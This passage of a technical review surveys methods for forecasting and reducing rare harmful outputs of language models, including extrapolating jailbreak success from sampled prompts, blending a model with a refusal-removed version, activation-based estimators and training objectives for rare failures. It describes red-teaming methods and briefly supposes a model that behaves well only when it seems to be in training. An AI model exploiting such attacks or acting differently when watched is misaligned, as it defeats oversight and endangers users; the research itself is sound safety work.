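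The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families, and one of them, the Gumbel, has a tail of this shape. Only an analogy supports expecting a Gumbel here. A language model's loss falls as a power of the compute used to train it, and picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. Neither the theory nor the analogy determines how many prompts a tester needs before the line becomes a good approximation.

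Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To avoid repeated sampling, they calculated the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the key fact, which takes a single pass through the model. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum. Across all their settings, some of which used as few as 100 evaluation prompts, 72% were within that range.

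Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and 72% of forecasts too low.

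A fixed sentence also misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest rate in the evaluation set would not rise. But 500 answers are too few to measure a rate much below 1 in 500, and the test used only 10,000 prompts in total.

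Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with their importance-sampling estimates, which count any harmful answer. If a share *F* of evaluation prompts have a rate no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts has a higher rate is 1 − *F*<sup>*n*</sup>. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded StrongREJECT queries to an evaluation set and the rest to a "deployment" set, and the predictions were accurate. But this was an easy test, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

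### Kinds of prompt that the evaluation lacks

Forecasts did much worse on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

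They show mathematically that the forecast's error combines chance, curvature in the tail, and the effect of kinds of prompt missing from the evaluation set. With ten scores, chance raises the forecast on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Missing kinds of prompt lower it. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, an evaluation set of 1,000 will probably contain none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts for each substance by giving one model the same instruction repeatedly, so those prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

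Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make the forecast accurate, rather than improving the forecaster, because no forecaster can recover information that the evaluation prompts don't contain. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's highest scores from the small set, and use the squared error as the training loss. In a game where the model must keep a password from users who try to extract it, this reduced the squared error on held-out passwords by a factor of about 60.

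Training can also make a forecast more accurate by making the model predictably dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore lets a prompt's score affect the update only in the direction that lowers the score.

### Blending a model with a less safe version

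Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri introduced Logit Path Extrapolation in May 2026. It estimates the failure rate on a single prompt from blends like those in the opening example. At each token, the method runs both models on the same text and combines their logits:

blended logits = *α* × target's logits + (1 − *α*) × unsafe model's logits.

The method samples each token from a blend of a target model and an unsafe model. The target was Qwen 3 4B, and the unsafe model was a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in *α* wherever the rate was below about 50%.

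The method starts at *α* = 0.95, near the target of *α* = 1, and lowers *α* in steps of 0.05, running ten rollouts at each step, until at least half comply. It then raises *α* again, running up to 100 rollouts per step, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the rates and extends it to the target.

The test used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that Qwen 3 4B had not complied with in 100 rollouts. The task was to separate the requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never complied with. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it did better than importance sampling.

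The score in this comparison was the chance that a method gives a higher estimate to a request from the first group than to one from the second. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the score unchanged. The result therefore supports using the method to find requests that deserve more testing, but doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate.

The importance-sampling baseline was also weak, because it reweighted whole responses from the unsafe model without any of the refinements that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

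### Checking the extrapolated rates

In a follow-up, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (October 2026) compare estimated rates with direct counts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. One failure was comparing two secret tokens with an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

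Their path starts from the base model's token log-probabilities and subtracts *α* times the change that fine-tuning made to them, so it needs no separate unsafe model. The fine-tuned model is at *α* = −1, the base model is at 0, and higher values give models that fail more often.

Logit Path Extrapolation needs failure rates at several points to find the slope of the line, but ALE gets the slope from a single batch. The failure rate *P*(*α*) is the sum of the probabilities *p*<sub>*α*</sub>(*y*) of all failing responses *y*. Differentiating this sum and dividing by *P*(*α*) gives

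d log *P*/d*α* = Σ (*p*<sub>*α*</sub>(*y*)/*P*(*α*)) × d log *p*<sub>*α*</sub>(*y*)/d*α*.

The right-hand side is the average, over failures, of how quickly each failure's log-probability changes with *α*. This can be computed exactly for each failure from the two models' token probabilities. In one example, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed at *α* = 4.5, a rate of 12%, and the same 124 failures also gave the slope.

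To choose where to measure, ALE generates rollouts at many values of *α* and calculates how far each blend has moved from the base model. This needs no judge. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The table compares ALE with importance sampling that used the cross-entropy method to choose a proposal from the same path.

| Task | Method | Typical factor of error | Rollouts judged | Rollouts generated |
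|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions | Extrapolation | 1.36 | 14,300 | 50,200 |
| Short expressions | Importance sampling | 1.19 | 56,100 | 56,100 |
| Function bodies | Extrapolation | 1.39 | 7,200 | 19,000 |
| Function bodies | Importance sampling | 1.42 | 20,700 | 20,700 |

Extrapolation was no longer clearly more accurate when the comparison used a better-chosen proposal. It needed about a quarter to a third as many judged rollouts but nearly as many generated ones, so it mainly helps when judging is expensive.

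### Failures that the unsafe model doesn't produce

Extrapolation can go wrong if the target and the unsafe model fail in different ways. In the earlier example, nine in ten of the target's deceptive emails follow a warning. Suppose the unsafe model never gives a warning. As its share of the blend grows, deceptive emails without a warning become common, while those with a warning stay too rare to appear. The fitted line therefore tracks only the emails without a warning and ends near 10<sup>-6</sup>, a tenth of the true rate.

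The formula for the blend shows why the errors can go in either direction. As *α* varies, the log-probability of any single response follows a curve that bends downwards, so a straight line extended from the high-rate end is too high. Adding together responses whose probabilities change at different speeds bends the curve upwards, so the line is too low. The line is accurate only where these two effects roughly cancel.

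Reichherzer and colleagues measured how often the problem arises. For each function-writing task, they calculated coverage, the share of the target's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified failures. The table below shows six of their twelve targets. The results in the importance-sampling column come from reweighting the same rollouts that ALE used.

| Measured rate | Coverage | Extrapolation ÷ measured rate | Importance sampling ÷ measured rate |
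|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 1.1 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 3.9 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 9.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

Extrapolation gave good estimates for two targets even though none of their failing programs appeared in the amplified sample. Reversing the fine-tuning may raise the probability of many insecure programs at a similar pace, so the sampled ones show the trend for the rest. But the third estimate was eight times too low, and a tester without the direct count could not have told it from the first two. Importance sampling was more accurate where coverage was high. This evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code, and every target failed often enough for Reichherzer and colleagues to count at least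 five failures directly.

### Extrapolating from activations

*Quadratic logit decomposition*, which Wu and Hilton developed alongside their importance-sampling methods, can estimate a rate without observing any failures. In their setting of random prompts and single-token outputs, the activation just before the output layer determines which token the model outputs.

1. Run the model on *n* random prompts and record this activation for each.
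2. Choose a direction and split every activation into a part along that direction, *a*, and a remainder, *b*, after rescaling the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Pair every *a* with every *b*, which makes *n*<sup>2</sup> artificial activations.
4. Calculate the share of these for which the model would output the rare token.

With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to detect rates around 10<sup>-9</sup>. Sorting the values of *a* avoids checking each pair separately. Wu and Hilton choose the direction by finding the smallest rescaled activation that produces the token, hoping that both parts will then contribute about equally.

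The pairing assumes that *a* and *b* are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for one prompt in 10,000. The method's estimate will be about 10<sup>-8</sup>. If one in 100 of the prompts with an extreme *a* also has an extreme *b*, the true rate is 10<sup>-6</sup>, a hundred times higher. Prompts with both parts extreme would be too rare to have much effect on the correlation, and there would be a 94% chance that the sample contained none.

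In Wu and Hilton's tests, the method was better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. GA-AMLS, the splitting method for activations, relies on a similar approximation and has since done better on the same models.

### The case for estimating without examples

Despite these results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton work, is more interested in activation-based estimates than in importance sampling. Importance sampling has to find failures to estimate how often they occur, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2<sup>-256</sup>.

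The larger attraction of such estimates is that developers could train a model to lower them. Gradient descent can do this if the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's weights. As ARC explains, doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause the failure and train on them. An activation-based estimate could supply a gradient even if the search found nothing. This would matter most for a model that behaves well whenever it seems to be in training, since the prompts that reveal its bad behaviour might be very hard to find. However, the estimate would have to remain accurate during training. Training against an estimate from quadratic logit decomposition could lower the estimate by making *a* and *b* dependent, without making the failure any rarer.

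ARC has since concentrated on beating plain sampling by using a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, reaching 10<sup>-18</sup> from about 3 million samples. That estimate would be rough. Getting the relative error down to 20% would take about 75 million samples if each one tested all three conditions, while plain sampling would need 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

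It is hard to know whether the conditions are independent, and ARC does not expect people to understand a network well enough to work this out. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, that an algorithm can use to estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The explanation would be written in a formal language, and people might not be able to understand it.

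In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) achieved part of this for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any input. The algorithm tracks the most important departures from a normal distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although ARC had not optimised the code, which was often slower in practice. It also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare outputs to within 30% when they were 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation.

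ARC also trained one small network to imitate another by gradient descent on such an estimate. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to build an estimator of catastrophic behaviour that withstands attempts to fool it, then train a model until the estimate is acceptably small.

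The algorithm does not yet work on trained networks. Training can make more complicated departures from a normal distribution important, and an estimator needs information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as a second set of data, updated at every training step, but has not yet found a way to compute it.

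## Writing a training objective on a rate and estimating its gradient

ARC's differentiable estimates don't yet work on trained networks, so trainers have to estimate from sampled rollouts how changing a model's parameters would change its failure rate. How much they learn from a batch depends on how many failures it contains and which function of the rate they are trying to lower.

### The gradient of a rate

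As in importance sampling, the behaviour rate is *p* = Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the model's probability of producing the rollout *x* and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The judge's verdict on a finished rollout does not depend on the model's parameters, so only the probabilities change when the parameters do:

∇*p* = Σ *h*(*x*)∇*P*(*x*).

This sum runs over all possible rollouts, which nobody can list. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log *P*(*x*) = ∇*P*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), so *P*(*x*)∇log *P*(*x*) can replace ∇*P*(*x*):

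∇*p* = Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*)∇log *P*(*x*) = E[*h*(*x*)*S*(*x*)],

where *S*(*x*) = ∇log *P*(*x*) is the direction that makes the rollout more probable. The trainer can therefore draw *N* rollouts, add up *S* for those that fail, divide by *N*, and move the parameters the opposite way. This is ordinary policy-gradient training with a penalty of 1 for each failure.

If the failure rate is 10<sup>-5</sup> and each update uses a batch of 1,000 rollouts, about one batch in 100 contains a failure, and the gradient estimated from each of the others is zero. Subtracting a baseline would give the harmless rollouts a small weight but hardly reduce the noise. Averaging over 25 failures, which gives a relative error of about 20% in the failure count, takes about 2.5 million rollouts.

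The gradient also shrinks as training succeeds, because ∇*p* is *p* times the average of *S* over failures. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of failing. Each update then lowers log *p* by an amount proportional to *p*, so each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many updates as the one before. If going from 1% to 0.1% takes 900 updates, going from 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> takes 90,000. The trainer sees the same number of failures during each reduction, but they are spread over more updates. If training for helpfulness also pushes the model towards compliance with constant strength, the rate stops falling once the two effects balance.

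### Penalising the logarithm of the rate

Minimising log *p* instead keeps the push constant. Its gradient is

∇log *p* = ∇*p*/*p* = E[*S*(*x*) | failure],

which is an average over failures only. In the one-parameter model, every tenfold reduction now takes the same number of updates. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give an exact way to estimate this gradient, which for failures means sampling until a fixed number have appeared and averaging *S* over them. With 25 failures per update and a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, that again takes 2.5 million rollouts on average.

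A cheaper version uses a fixed batch of *N* rollouts, averages over whatever failures it contains, and skips the update if there are none. Its expected value is

[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>]∇log *p*.

The bracket is the chance that the batch contains a failure. For 1,000 rollouts at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> it is 0.01, so the average update is 1% of the gradient the trainer wanted. This update is almost exactly 1,000∇*p*, so the trainer could get nearly the same update by penalising *p* itself with a learning rate 1,000 times as high. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that this shortcut optimises a truncated version of the logarithm. The logarithm equals the infinite series −Σ(1 − *p*)<sup>*j*</sup>/*j*, and a batch of *N* rollouts gives an unbiased gradient for the first *N* terms. More rollouts therefore change the objective as well as reducing the noise. The trainer can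 also draw failures from a separate sampler.

Most of this work is about raising the rate of correct answers to maths problems, and some of its advantages reverse when the aim is to lower a failure rate. Averaging the logarithm of the success rate over prompts puts the most weight on hard prompts, where successes are few. Doing the same with the failure rate puts the most weight on the safest prompts, so lowering one prompt's rate from 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> counts as much as lowering another's from 10% to 1%. The logarithm of the average rate is better for reducing failures overall, because it weights all failures equally, whichever prompts they come from. Relabelling harmless rollouts as successes and using the logarithm of their rate does not help, because the gradient of log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate, is −∇*p*/(1 − *p*), which is nearly the plain gradient −∇*p*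 when failures are rare.

### Why an estimated rate cannot go into a curved function

Plain sampling gives an unbiased estimate of *p*, but a curved function of that estimate is usually biased. The average of a function's values differs from its value at the average unless the function is a straight line over the range of the estimates. With 1,000 rollouts and a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, the estimated rate is almost always 0 or 0.001, with square roots of 0 and 0.032. Over many such estimates, the square root averages about 0.0003, a tenth of the true value of 0.0032. The bias is worse for the logarithm, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

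A penalty for exceeding a ceiling has a sharp corner at the limit. Suppose the penalty is max(0, *p* − limit) with a limit of 10<sup>-5</sup>, and the trainer estimates the rate *p* from 1,000 rollouts. The estimate is either 0 or at least 10<sup>-3</sup>, so the estimated penalty is either zero or at least 99 times the limit. If the true rate is 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, half the limit, the correct penalty is zero, but the estimated penalty averages 4.95 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, or 99% of the true rate.

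The gradient has the same problem. It should be ∇*p* above the limit and zero below it. But any batch that contains a failure has an estimated rate above the limit, so the penalty applies to every sampled failure. On average, the estimated gradient is exactly ∇*p*, as if there were no limit. Training therefore keeps constraining the model even when its true rate is below the limit.

Trainers can do better by adjusting a penalty's weight over many updates, as Han did. If each update adds a small multiple of (estimated rate − limit) to the weight, the change is linear in the estimate and so has no bias, except that the weight cannot go below zero. In the example, a batch with one failure raises the weight by 99 times as much as a clean batch lowers it, and these changes cancel on average when the true rate equals the limit. But distinguishing a rate at the limit from one twice as high takes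 about a million rollouts, which would contain about 10 failures in the first case and 20 in the second. With batches of 1,000, the weight would therefore need around 1,000 updates to respond reliably, and the model would be changing during those updates.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, cite a theorem of Kolmogorov that a function of *p* has an unbiased estimator from a fixed number *N* of independent rollouts, each a failure or not, only if it is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *N*. The logarithm, the square root and the ceiling are not polynomials, so they have no such estimator. The theorem does not apply to Davis and Recht's method for the logarithm, because that method does not fix the number of rollouts in advance.

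### The chance of any failure in *n* uses

The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, is a polynomial of degree *n*, so the trainer can estimate it without bias from *n* or more rollouts. Researchers know it as pass-at-*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If *K* of *N* rollouts fail, the unbiased estimate is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*),

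where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. It is the share of all possible sets of *n* rollouts that contain a failure. With four rollouts, one failure and *n* = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the failure, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the estimated rate of 1/4 into the formula would give 1 − (3/4)<sup>2</sup> = 0.44, which is too low on average.

The gradient is *n*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>∇*p*. The factor (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> is there because a failure changes the outcome only if the other *n* − 1 uses are all clean. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) estimates that factor for each rollout from the other rollouts in the batch, which keeps the two parts of the product independent:

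(*n*/*N*) × [C(*N* − *K*, *n* − 1)/C(*N* − 1, *n* − 1)] × (sum of *S* over the failures).

Walder and Karkhanis use a different version with the same average, which also gives some weight to the harmless rollouts. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat the case *N* = *n* and weight each rollout by how much the group's score would change without it. With yes-or-no outcomes, only groups with exactly one failure give any signal. Tang and colleagues note that the signal is densest when *p* is around 1/*n*. They also prove that subtracting the mean weight, a common way to reduce noise, shifts the objective from *n* uses to *n* − 1.

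This objective can help greatly when the rare event is a success. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 16 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary training solved only 12% of the training puzzles at some point during training, while training for at least one success in eight attempts solved 84%. Each success makes the next one more likely, so a small early gain can compound. When training against failures, each useful update instead makes the next failure harder to find.

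The requirement of at least *n* rollouts is also hard to meet for a developer who cares about a million uses. If *p* is far below one in a million, penalising *p* works just as well, because the chance of any failure is then very nearly *np*. If *p* is far above one in a million, a failure is almost certain and the gradient is almost zero, so training would have to begin with some other objective. For example, at *p* = 10<sup>-3</sup> and *n* = 100,000, halving the rate would leave the chance of a failure at practically 100%.

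### Matching the rates in two contexts

To make the failure rate *p* in one context match the failure rate *q* in another, a trainer can penalise the squared gap, (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>. With *q* held fixed, the gradient is 2(*p* − *q*)∇*p*. Both *p* − *q* and ∇*p* are small when failures are rare, so dividing both rates by ten makes the gradient a hundred times smaller.

Squaring an estimated gap also adds bias. With *N* rollouts in each context, the squared gap between the estimated rates averages

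(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*.

Training on it therefore lowers *p* even when the rates already match. Suppose *p* is 0.1%, *q* is 0.3% and the trainer uses 128 rollouts per context. Training should raise *p*, because the correct gradient is 2(*p* − *q*)∇*p* = −0.004∇*p*. The unwanted term adds about 1/128, or 0.008, to the coefficient on ∇*p*, so the total coefficient is positive and training lowers *p* instead. We can remove the bias by estimating *p* separately for each failing rollout, leaving that rollout out. This makes the estimated gap independent of the rollout it multiplies, but it doesn't remove the noise.

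The table compares the objectives. The *push* is how fast the objective falls as log *p* falls, which is *p* times the factor in the second column. The last column gives the number of rollouts needed for one update to average over about 25 failures. Where the sign of the update depends on a comparison, that number is also large enough to make the comparison at the 5% significance and 80% power used earlier.

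| Objective | Factor on ∇*p* | Push at 10<sup>-3</sup> | Push at 10<sup>-5</sup> | Rollouts for one update at 10<sup>-5</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.5 million |
| log *p* | 1/*p* | 1 | 1 | 2.5 million |
| max(0, *p* − limit) | 1 above the limit, 0 below | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> or 0 | 2.5 million, or 25 million if *p* is 20% above the limit |
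| Any failure in *n* = 100,000 uses | *n*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> | almost 0 | 0.37 | 2.5 million |
| (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, with *q* = *p*/2 | 2(*p* − *q*) | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-10</sup> | 4.7 million in each context |

Changing the objective can change the size of the gradient by many orders of magnitude, but it hardly reduces the number of rollouts needed. All five gradients are multiples of ∇*p*, and the trainer has to estimate ∇*p* from failures.

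### What GRPO does to rare failures

Besides subtracting the group's mean reward, GRPO in its usual form divides by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht showed in 2025 that this division changes the objective. If the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be exact, the expected update is the plain gradient divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome:

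∇*p*/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*, so GRPO maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success rate instead of the success rate itself.

The success rate *s* is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the failure rate. Since arcsin √(1 − *p*) = π/2 − arcsin √*p*, maximising arcsin √*s* is the same as minimising arcsin √*p*. When *p* is small, arcsin √*p* is nearly √*p*, so GRPO in effect penalises 2√*p*. Its push is √*p*, which is 0.003 at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, or 316 times that of the plain penalty. In the one-parameter model, each tenfold reduction would take about three times as many updates as the last, rather than ten times as many.

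But real groups are small. Take a group of *k* rollouts in which a failure earns −1 and anything else earns 0, and suppose *p* is far below 1/*k*. Nearly every group has no failures and contributes nothing. Almost all the others have exactly one. Such a group has a mean of −1/*k* and a standard deviation of √(*k* − 1)/*k*, so the failing rollout's normalised reward is

(−1 + 1/*k*)/(√(*k* − 1)/*k*) = −√(*k* − 1).

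A group contains one failure with probability of about *kp*, and the update divides by *k*. The expected update therefore lowers the rate along

*kp* × (1/*k*) × √(*k* − 1) × E[*S* | failure] = √(*k* − 1)∇*p*.

(The harmless rollouts in the group add a term smaller by a factor of *p*.) The square root of *p* has disappeared, leaving the plain gradient times a constant, which is 3.9 for groups of 16 and 11.3 for groups of 128. The table, calculated from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, shows the change for groups of 128.

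| Failure rate | Factor on ∇*p*, very large groups | Factor on ∇*p*, groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 10.9 |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 100 | 11.2 |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 316 | 11.3 |

Even this constant holds only if failures alone affect the reward. If a helpfulness score also varies within the group, with standard deviation *σ*, the factor is roughly 1/√(*σ*<sup>2</sup> + 1/*k*). With *σ* = 0.5 and groups of 128, it falls from 11.3 to about 2.

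*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) proves a general result that explains why other formulas would do no better. For any rule that weights the failures in a group of *N* rollouts according to how many there are, the expected update is ∇*p* times a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *N* − 1. When *p* is far below 1/*N*, only the polynomial's constant term matters, and it equals *N* times the weight given to a lone failure. The multiplier on ∇*p* therefore can't keep growing as failures get rarer. A larger weight on lone failures raises the constant, but it increases the noise by the same factor.

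### Giving some prompts more rollouts

If failures are too rare for one group size to suit every prompt, the trainer can vary the group size. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) does this for correct answers to maths problems. Its objective averages a function *f*(*p*) of each prompt's success rate *p*, so each prompt's gradient is weighted by *f*′(*p*), which is 1/*p* when *f* is the logarithm. Multiplying by this weight doesn't help when a small group contains no successes, because the estimated gradient is then zero. The method therefore applies some or all of the weight by varying the number of rollouts per prompt.

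One version estimates each prompt's success rate in advance, either with a small predictor or from a running tally that gives older results less weight. It then gives the prompt rollouts in proportion to 1/√*p* and multiplies the gradient by the remaining 1/√*p*. A prior keeps the estimate above zero after a run without successes, so the method never drops a prompt. Another version, which needs no estimates, generates rollouts in rounds until each prompt has enough successes, or enough of both successes and failures, or reaches a maximum number of rollouts. Sampling until the first success takes 1/*p* rollouts on average, so this produces the wanted allocation.

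In the main tests, the sequential versions generated up to 32 rollouts per prompt but trained on only four. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over four sets of maths problems was as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts per prompt | 45.3% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts per prompt | 47.3% |
| Sampling until there are enough successes | 46.1% |
| Sampling until there are enough of both | 47.6% |

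The last method matched the results of groups of 16 with fewer rollouts. But each update took 290 seconds, compared with 102 for GRPO with four rollouts. On the 7B model the ratio was smaller, 375 seconds to 236, partly because updating a larger model takes a bigger share of the time. *SERA* (2026) also gives more rollouts to prompts with low success rates, because a fixed group size shrinks the logarithm's gradient most for those prompts.

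In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the number of rollouts first fell as the model improved, then rose again after about 300 updates, because wrong answers had become rare and the method had to sample more to find them. In safety training, failures would be rare from the start. With a maximum of 32 rollouts, a prompt with a failure rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> would reach the maximum without a failure 99.97% of the time. If all the prompts were like that, the method would give nearly every prompt 32 rollouts.

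Adaptive allocation is more promising when a few prompts fail much more often than the rest, but the right rule depends on the objective. The estimated gradient of the average failure rate has the least noise when each prompt gets rollouts in proportion to √*p*, where *p* is its failure rate, as in the Neyman allocation used for measurement. For the average of log *p*, the same calculation gives 1/√*p*, which is Xiong and colleagues' rule. Using that rule to reduce the total number of failures would give most of the rollouts to the safest prompts.

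Sampling until a failure appears can also bias an estimate of the rate made from the same rollouts. If the trainer stops at the first failure and estimates the rate as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of rollouts sampled, runs that end early pull the average up. When the true rate is 10<sup>-5</sup>, the estimate averages 11.5 times that rate. Stopping at the *K*th failure, with *K* at least 2, and using (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) removes the bias.

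### Capping the share of examples that get worse

The chance-constrained fine-tuning of Entesari and Fazlyab avoids the search for failures by defining its ceiling on quantities that the trainer can compute without sampling. It starts with a fixed set of requests, each paired with a safe answer. For each pair, let Δ be the amount by which fine-tuning has reduced the log-probability of the safe answer. The constraint is

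share of pairs with Δ > *τ* ≤ *α*,

where *τ* is the largest acceptable loss and *α* is the share of pairs allowed to exceed it. One pass through the model gives Δ exactly.

The share changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each pair's yes-or-no outcome with a ramp, max(1 + *β*(Δ − *τ*), 0), which is never smaller than the outcome it replaces. If the average ramp is at most *α*, the true share must be too. At every step, the method computes the ordinary fine-tuning update and checks whether it would bring the average ramp towards its limit too quickly. If so, it makes the smallest change to the update that prevents this. In symbols, let *L* be the fine-tuning loss, *g* the average ramp minus *α*, and *κ* a setting for how quickly the model may approach the limit. The update direction is

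−∇*L* − *λ*∇*g*, with *λ* = max(0, (*κg* − ∇*g*·∇*L*)/|∇*g*|<sup>2</sup>).

The main experiments used *τ* = 0.1, *β* = 10 and *α* = 0.05. These values simplify the ramp to 10 × max(Δ, 0), so the constraint caps the average of max(Δ, 0) at 0.005. This average differs from those that Entesari and Fazlyab criticise because gains on some pairs cannot cancel losses on others, and because the cap is tight enough to imply the 5% limit by Markov's inequality. The ramp also helps with small batches. Each step used only ten safety pairs, so the raw share could only be 0 or at least 10%, which is twice the limit.

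Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models to answer safely, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of which paired harmful requests with harmful answers. To measure harm, they gave the models 700 new harmful prompts and calculated the share of answers that a moderation model flagged. The table shows the results when the other half of the examples were school maths problems.

| Model | Harm before fine-tuning | Harm, ordinary fine-tuning | Harm, with constraint | Maths accuracy: before, ordinary, with constraint |
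|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0%, 63.3%, 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0%, 30.0%, 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5%, 35.5%, 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm within about one percentage point of its starting level, here and on two text-classification tasks, but it eliminated much of the gain in maths for two of the models. Raising the harmful share of the examples for one classification task from 5% to 50% increased the smaller Qwen model's harm from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint and from 42.5% to 54.6% without it. Each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

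However, *α* does not set the rate of harmful answers. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 left that rate between 30% and 32%. In another test, Entesari and Fazlyab started with a version of the smaller Qwen model that a different method had made safer. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 20.4% to 37.8% after constrained fine-tuning on a classification task, though they did not retune the settings for the new starting point. They conclude that the probability of the stored safe answers does not fully capture the extra safety. A model can keep those answers likely and still write more harmful ones. They suggest applying the constraint to a reward model's scores of the model's own responses. This would bring the constraint closer to the behaviour rate, but would again require sampling rare failures.

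## Training on failures drawn from a separate sampler

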